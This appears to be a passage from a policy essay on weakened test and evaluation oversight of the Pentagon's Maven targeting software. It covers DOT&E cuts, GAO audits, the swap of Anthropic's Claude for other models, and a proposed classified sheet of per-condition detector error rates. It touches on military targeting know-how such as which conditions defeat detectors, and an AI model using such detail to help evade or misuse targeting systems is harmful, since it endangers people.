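Maven's documentation may improve because of a memo that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed on 9 March 2026. In it, he ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, a formal program with its own budget line, by the end of September. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), Feinberg wrote that this would provide stable funding, "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and create clear lines of accountability. He also moved oversight from the NGA to the Pentagon's AI office and made the undersecretary for research and engineering responsible for authorizing the system.

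Emelia Probasco, who studied Maven's use in the 18th Airborne Corps, told DefenseScoop in *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) that the armed services don't take on training and maintenance in earnest until a system has the kind of status Maven is now getting. She said Maven lacked formal training because it hadn't had that status. She also thinks Maven grew so quickly because it had very little structure, and wonders whether the new status will stifle that growth.

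The promised standards are not public. Feinberg also allowed the research and engineering office to push back any deadline that would hurt delivery of the system to users. In August an official told DefenseScoop that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", which suggests the transition wasn't finished. The AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, Newsroom America reported. According to the department's description, reprinted by Soldier Systems, the office still supports Maven and is responsible for getting such tools to troops "at speed and scale". That responsibility will make it awkward for the office to report that a tool isn't ready.

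The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January puts more emphasis on speed. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, the department wants to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. The strategy also calls for a "wartime approach" to removing "blockers", including test and evaluation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the department now treats such barriers as operational risks, and he set up a team that can waive any requirement not written into law (Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

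Hegseth has a point about delay. If a new detector no longer confuses crane trucks with launchers, analysts have to keep using the old one, which still makes that mistake, until testing ends. But the team that can waive requirements belongs to the same research and engineering office that now authorizes Maven. Unless Congress puts the promised testing standards into law, that office could probably set them aside when they slow its work.

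Testing within 30 days is possible for some purposes. If a language model summarises 300 documents without a serious error, testers can be about 95% confident that its true error rate on documents like those is below 1%. Testing ten kinds of document this way would take 3,000 summaries. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, or two weeks' work for six or seven people. The testers would need a set of documents with known answers ready before the model came out. Thirty days is also too short to learn how tired analysts use the summaries at night, because that requires an exercise.

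### Cuts at the independent test office

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of new systems (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office*, 2025). Robert Behler, who ran the office during the first Trump administration, doubted that so few people could do everything the law requires (CBS News).

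The federal auditor GAO examined the results a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Authorized civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30, and the programs the office oversees from 265 to 173. Programs per civilian post therefore rose from about two to almost six. This ratio leaves out military staff and contractors, but the order also ended contractor support. For about two months, staff couldn't reach the central store of test data because a contractor ran it. Some had to take on programs in fields they didn't know, and they had less access to the secure rooms where they can read classified material.

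GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, and the list of programs shrank for more than one reason. GAO's main warning was that troops might receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). Even a cleared reviewer, who can ask for withheld documents, would find no record of a flaw that testers never had time to look for.

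Software like Maven may be especially easy for DOT&E to miss. The auditors suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require DOT&E to oversee classified programs and those on a faster purchasing track. In February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 faster-track efforts. DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026) now requires a government access card to open, so people outside the government can't easily check whether Maven is on it.

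On 30 July the office also removed the links to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. In mid-August POGO, a watchdog group, found that anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files on the same website, so removing the links can't have kept much from a foreign intelligence service. POGO also argues that the removal breaks laws requiring the Pentagon to publish such reports. The removal hides little about Maven, since the latest report had no chapter on it. The reports matter more as a way for outsiders to check that the office is still testing what it should.

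Testers seldom learn what happened after a system nominated the wrong target. Specialists who investigate deaths after a strike sometimes do. Central Command's civilian-harm team could have supplied such findings as a different kind of test result, but it had reportedly shrunk before the Minab strike, and fewer investigators means fewer field results to pass back.

### Replacing Claude in Maven

The replacement of Anthropic's Claude is the clearest case of a test result losing its value. Anthropic had refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of its models, and wanted to keep its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which requires Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from their work for the department, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Anthropic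 challenged the label in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had agreed to provide models on classified networks, but in spring 2026 CSIS could not establish which of them Maven would use.

Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said that the department had depended on a single AI vendor and would never do so again. Avoiding that dependence is sensible purchasing, and it also means that reviewers may work with several models, or with a different one next year.

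Palantir describes its software as model-agnostic, meaning it can connect to models from different companies. Those models will make different mistakes, because each company trains on different data and two models can respond differently to the same instructions. Maven's users have built their own assistants on top of the language model, and presumably adjusted the instructions until Claude gave good answers. After a switch to another model, somebody has to test those assistants again, including the ones whose makers have since moved to another post.

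When a new model makes fewer errors than the old one, reviewers may still miss more of them until they learn what to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model makes 50 errors in 1,000 summaries, and 40 of them are wrong dates. Reviewers have learned to check dates, so they catch 80% of those errors but only 10% of the others, and miss 17 in total. The new model makes 30 errors in 1,000 summaries, but three are wrong dates and the rest are omitted caveats. If reviewers kept their old habits, they would catch about five and miss 25. A tester who compared only the error totals would recommend the switch. That may be the right decision, but reviewers also need to be told that the new model's errors are mostly omitted caveats.

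### Congress and the auditors

Members of Congress have pressed the Pentagon on testing mostly by letter. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent the most detailed one (Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026)). The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published it on 12 August, with 26 numbered questions and a deadline two weeks later. The two lawmakers ask who decides which programs DOT&E oversees, whether contractors helped choose the ones it dropped, and what analysis the cuts were based on. The answers would help establish whether anyone independent is testing targeting software, but none of the questions covers what the people who use a system learn from the tests.

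In an earlier audit, published in December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on how the Pentagon tests weapons. One was that test policies should require continuing input from users. The department agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the August letter, the department had not yet carried out any of them. User input would matter for Maven because soldiers using it have noticed failures before anyone warned them, such as an algorithm performing worse because of the weather.

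The Pentagon's inspector general opened a review of earlier recommendations about AI on 29 June, and DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists the NGA among the notice's recipients. Such auditors can read classified files that journalists can't, but they usually check whether an organisation followed its procedures and seldom run a detector on a thousand pictures themselves. The unpublished Minab inquiry may hold better evidence about users, if its investigators recorded what was on each officer's screen.

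### What cleared reviewers could be told

The Pentagon declined to discuss Maven's transition with DefenseScoop, citing operational security. A former senior defence official found that hard to accept from a department that was posting videos of its strikes every day. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an enemy can learn little from a video of an explosion about how to avoid the next one, whereas an enemy who saw a table showing that a detector fails on vehicles under wet netting would know how to hide its vehicles.

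This table is also what a reviewer most needs. An overall accuracy figure is fairly safe to publish but doesn't help much in judging a particular nomination. Error rates for each condition are useful to both the analyst and the enemy, so the military has a strong case for keeping them out of public reports, but a much weaker one for withholding them from an analyst who already sees the drone's pictures and the target folder.

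A sheet for the invented truck detector might look like this, classified at the same level as the images.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version in use | 14, since Tuesday |
| Version tested | 13, in March |
| Threshold | 0.85 in the test, 0.75 now |
| "Launcher" detections that were right, clear overhead pictures | 188 of 200 |
| "Launcher" detections that were right, haze and low angle | 11 of 30 |
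| Common mistake | Crane trucks |
| Not tested | Snow, netting |

From these entries, the analyst who saw a hazy truck with a score of 0.81 would learn that such detections had been right about a third of the time, though on an older version and at a stricter threshold. With only 30 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 54%. Any rate in that range is a reason to ask for another picture before opening a target folder. The entries would not reveal the contractor's model weights or training images.

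The sheet would probably leak if all of Maven's users had it, but the command could limit it to analysts who review targets and give commanders a shorter version with the limits on use. A leak would still do harm, but less if engineers retrain the detector every few weeks, because the leaked sheet would soon be out of date. Frequent retraining would also mean that someone had to revise the sheet with every release.
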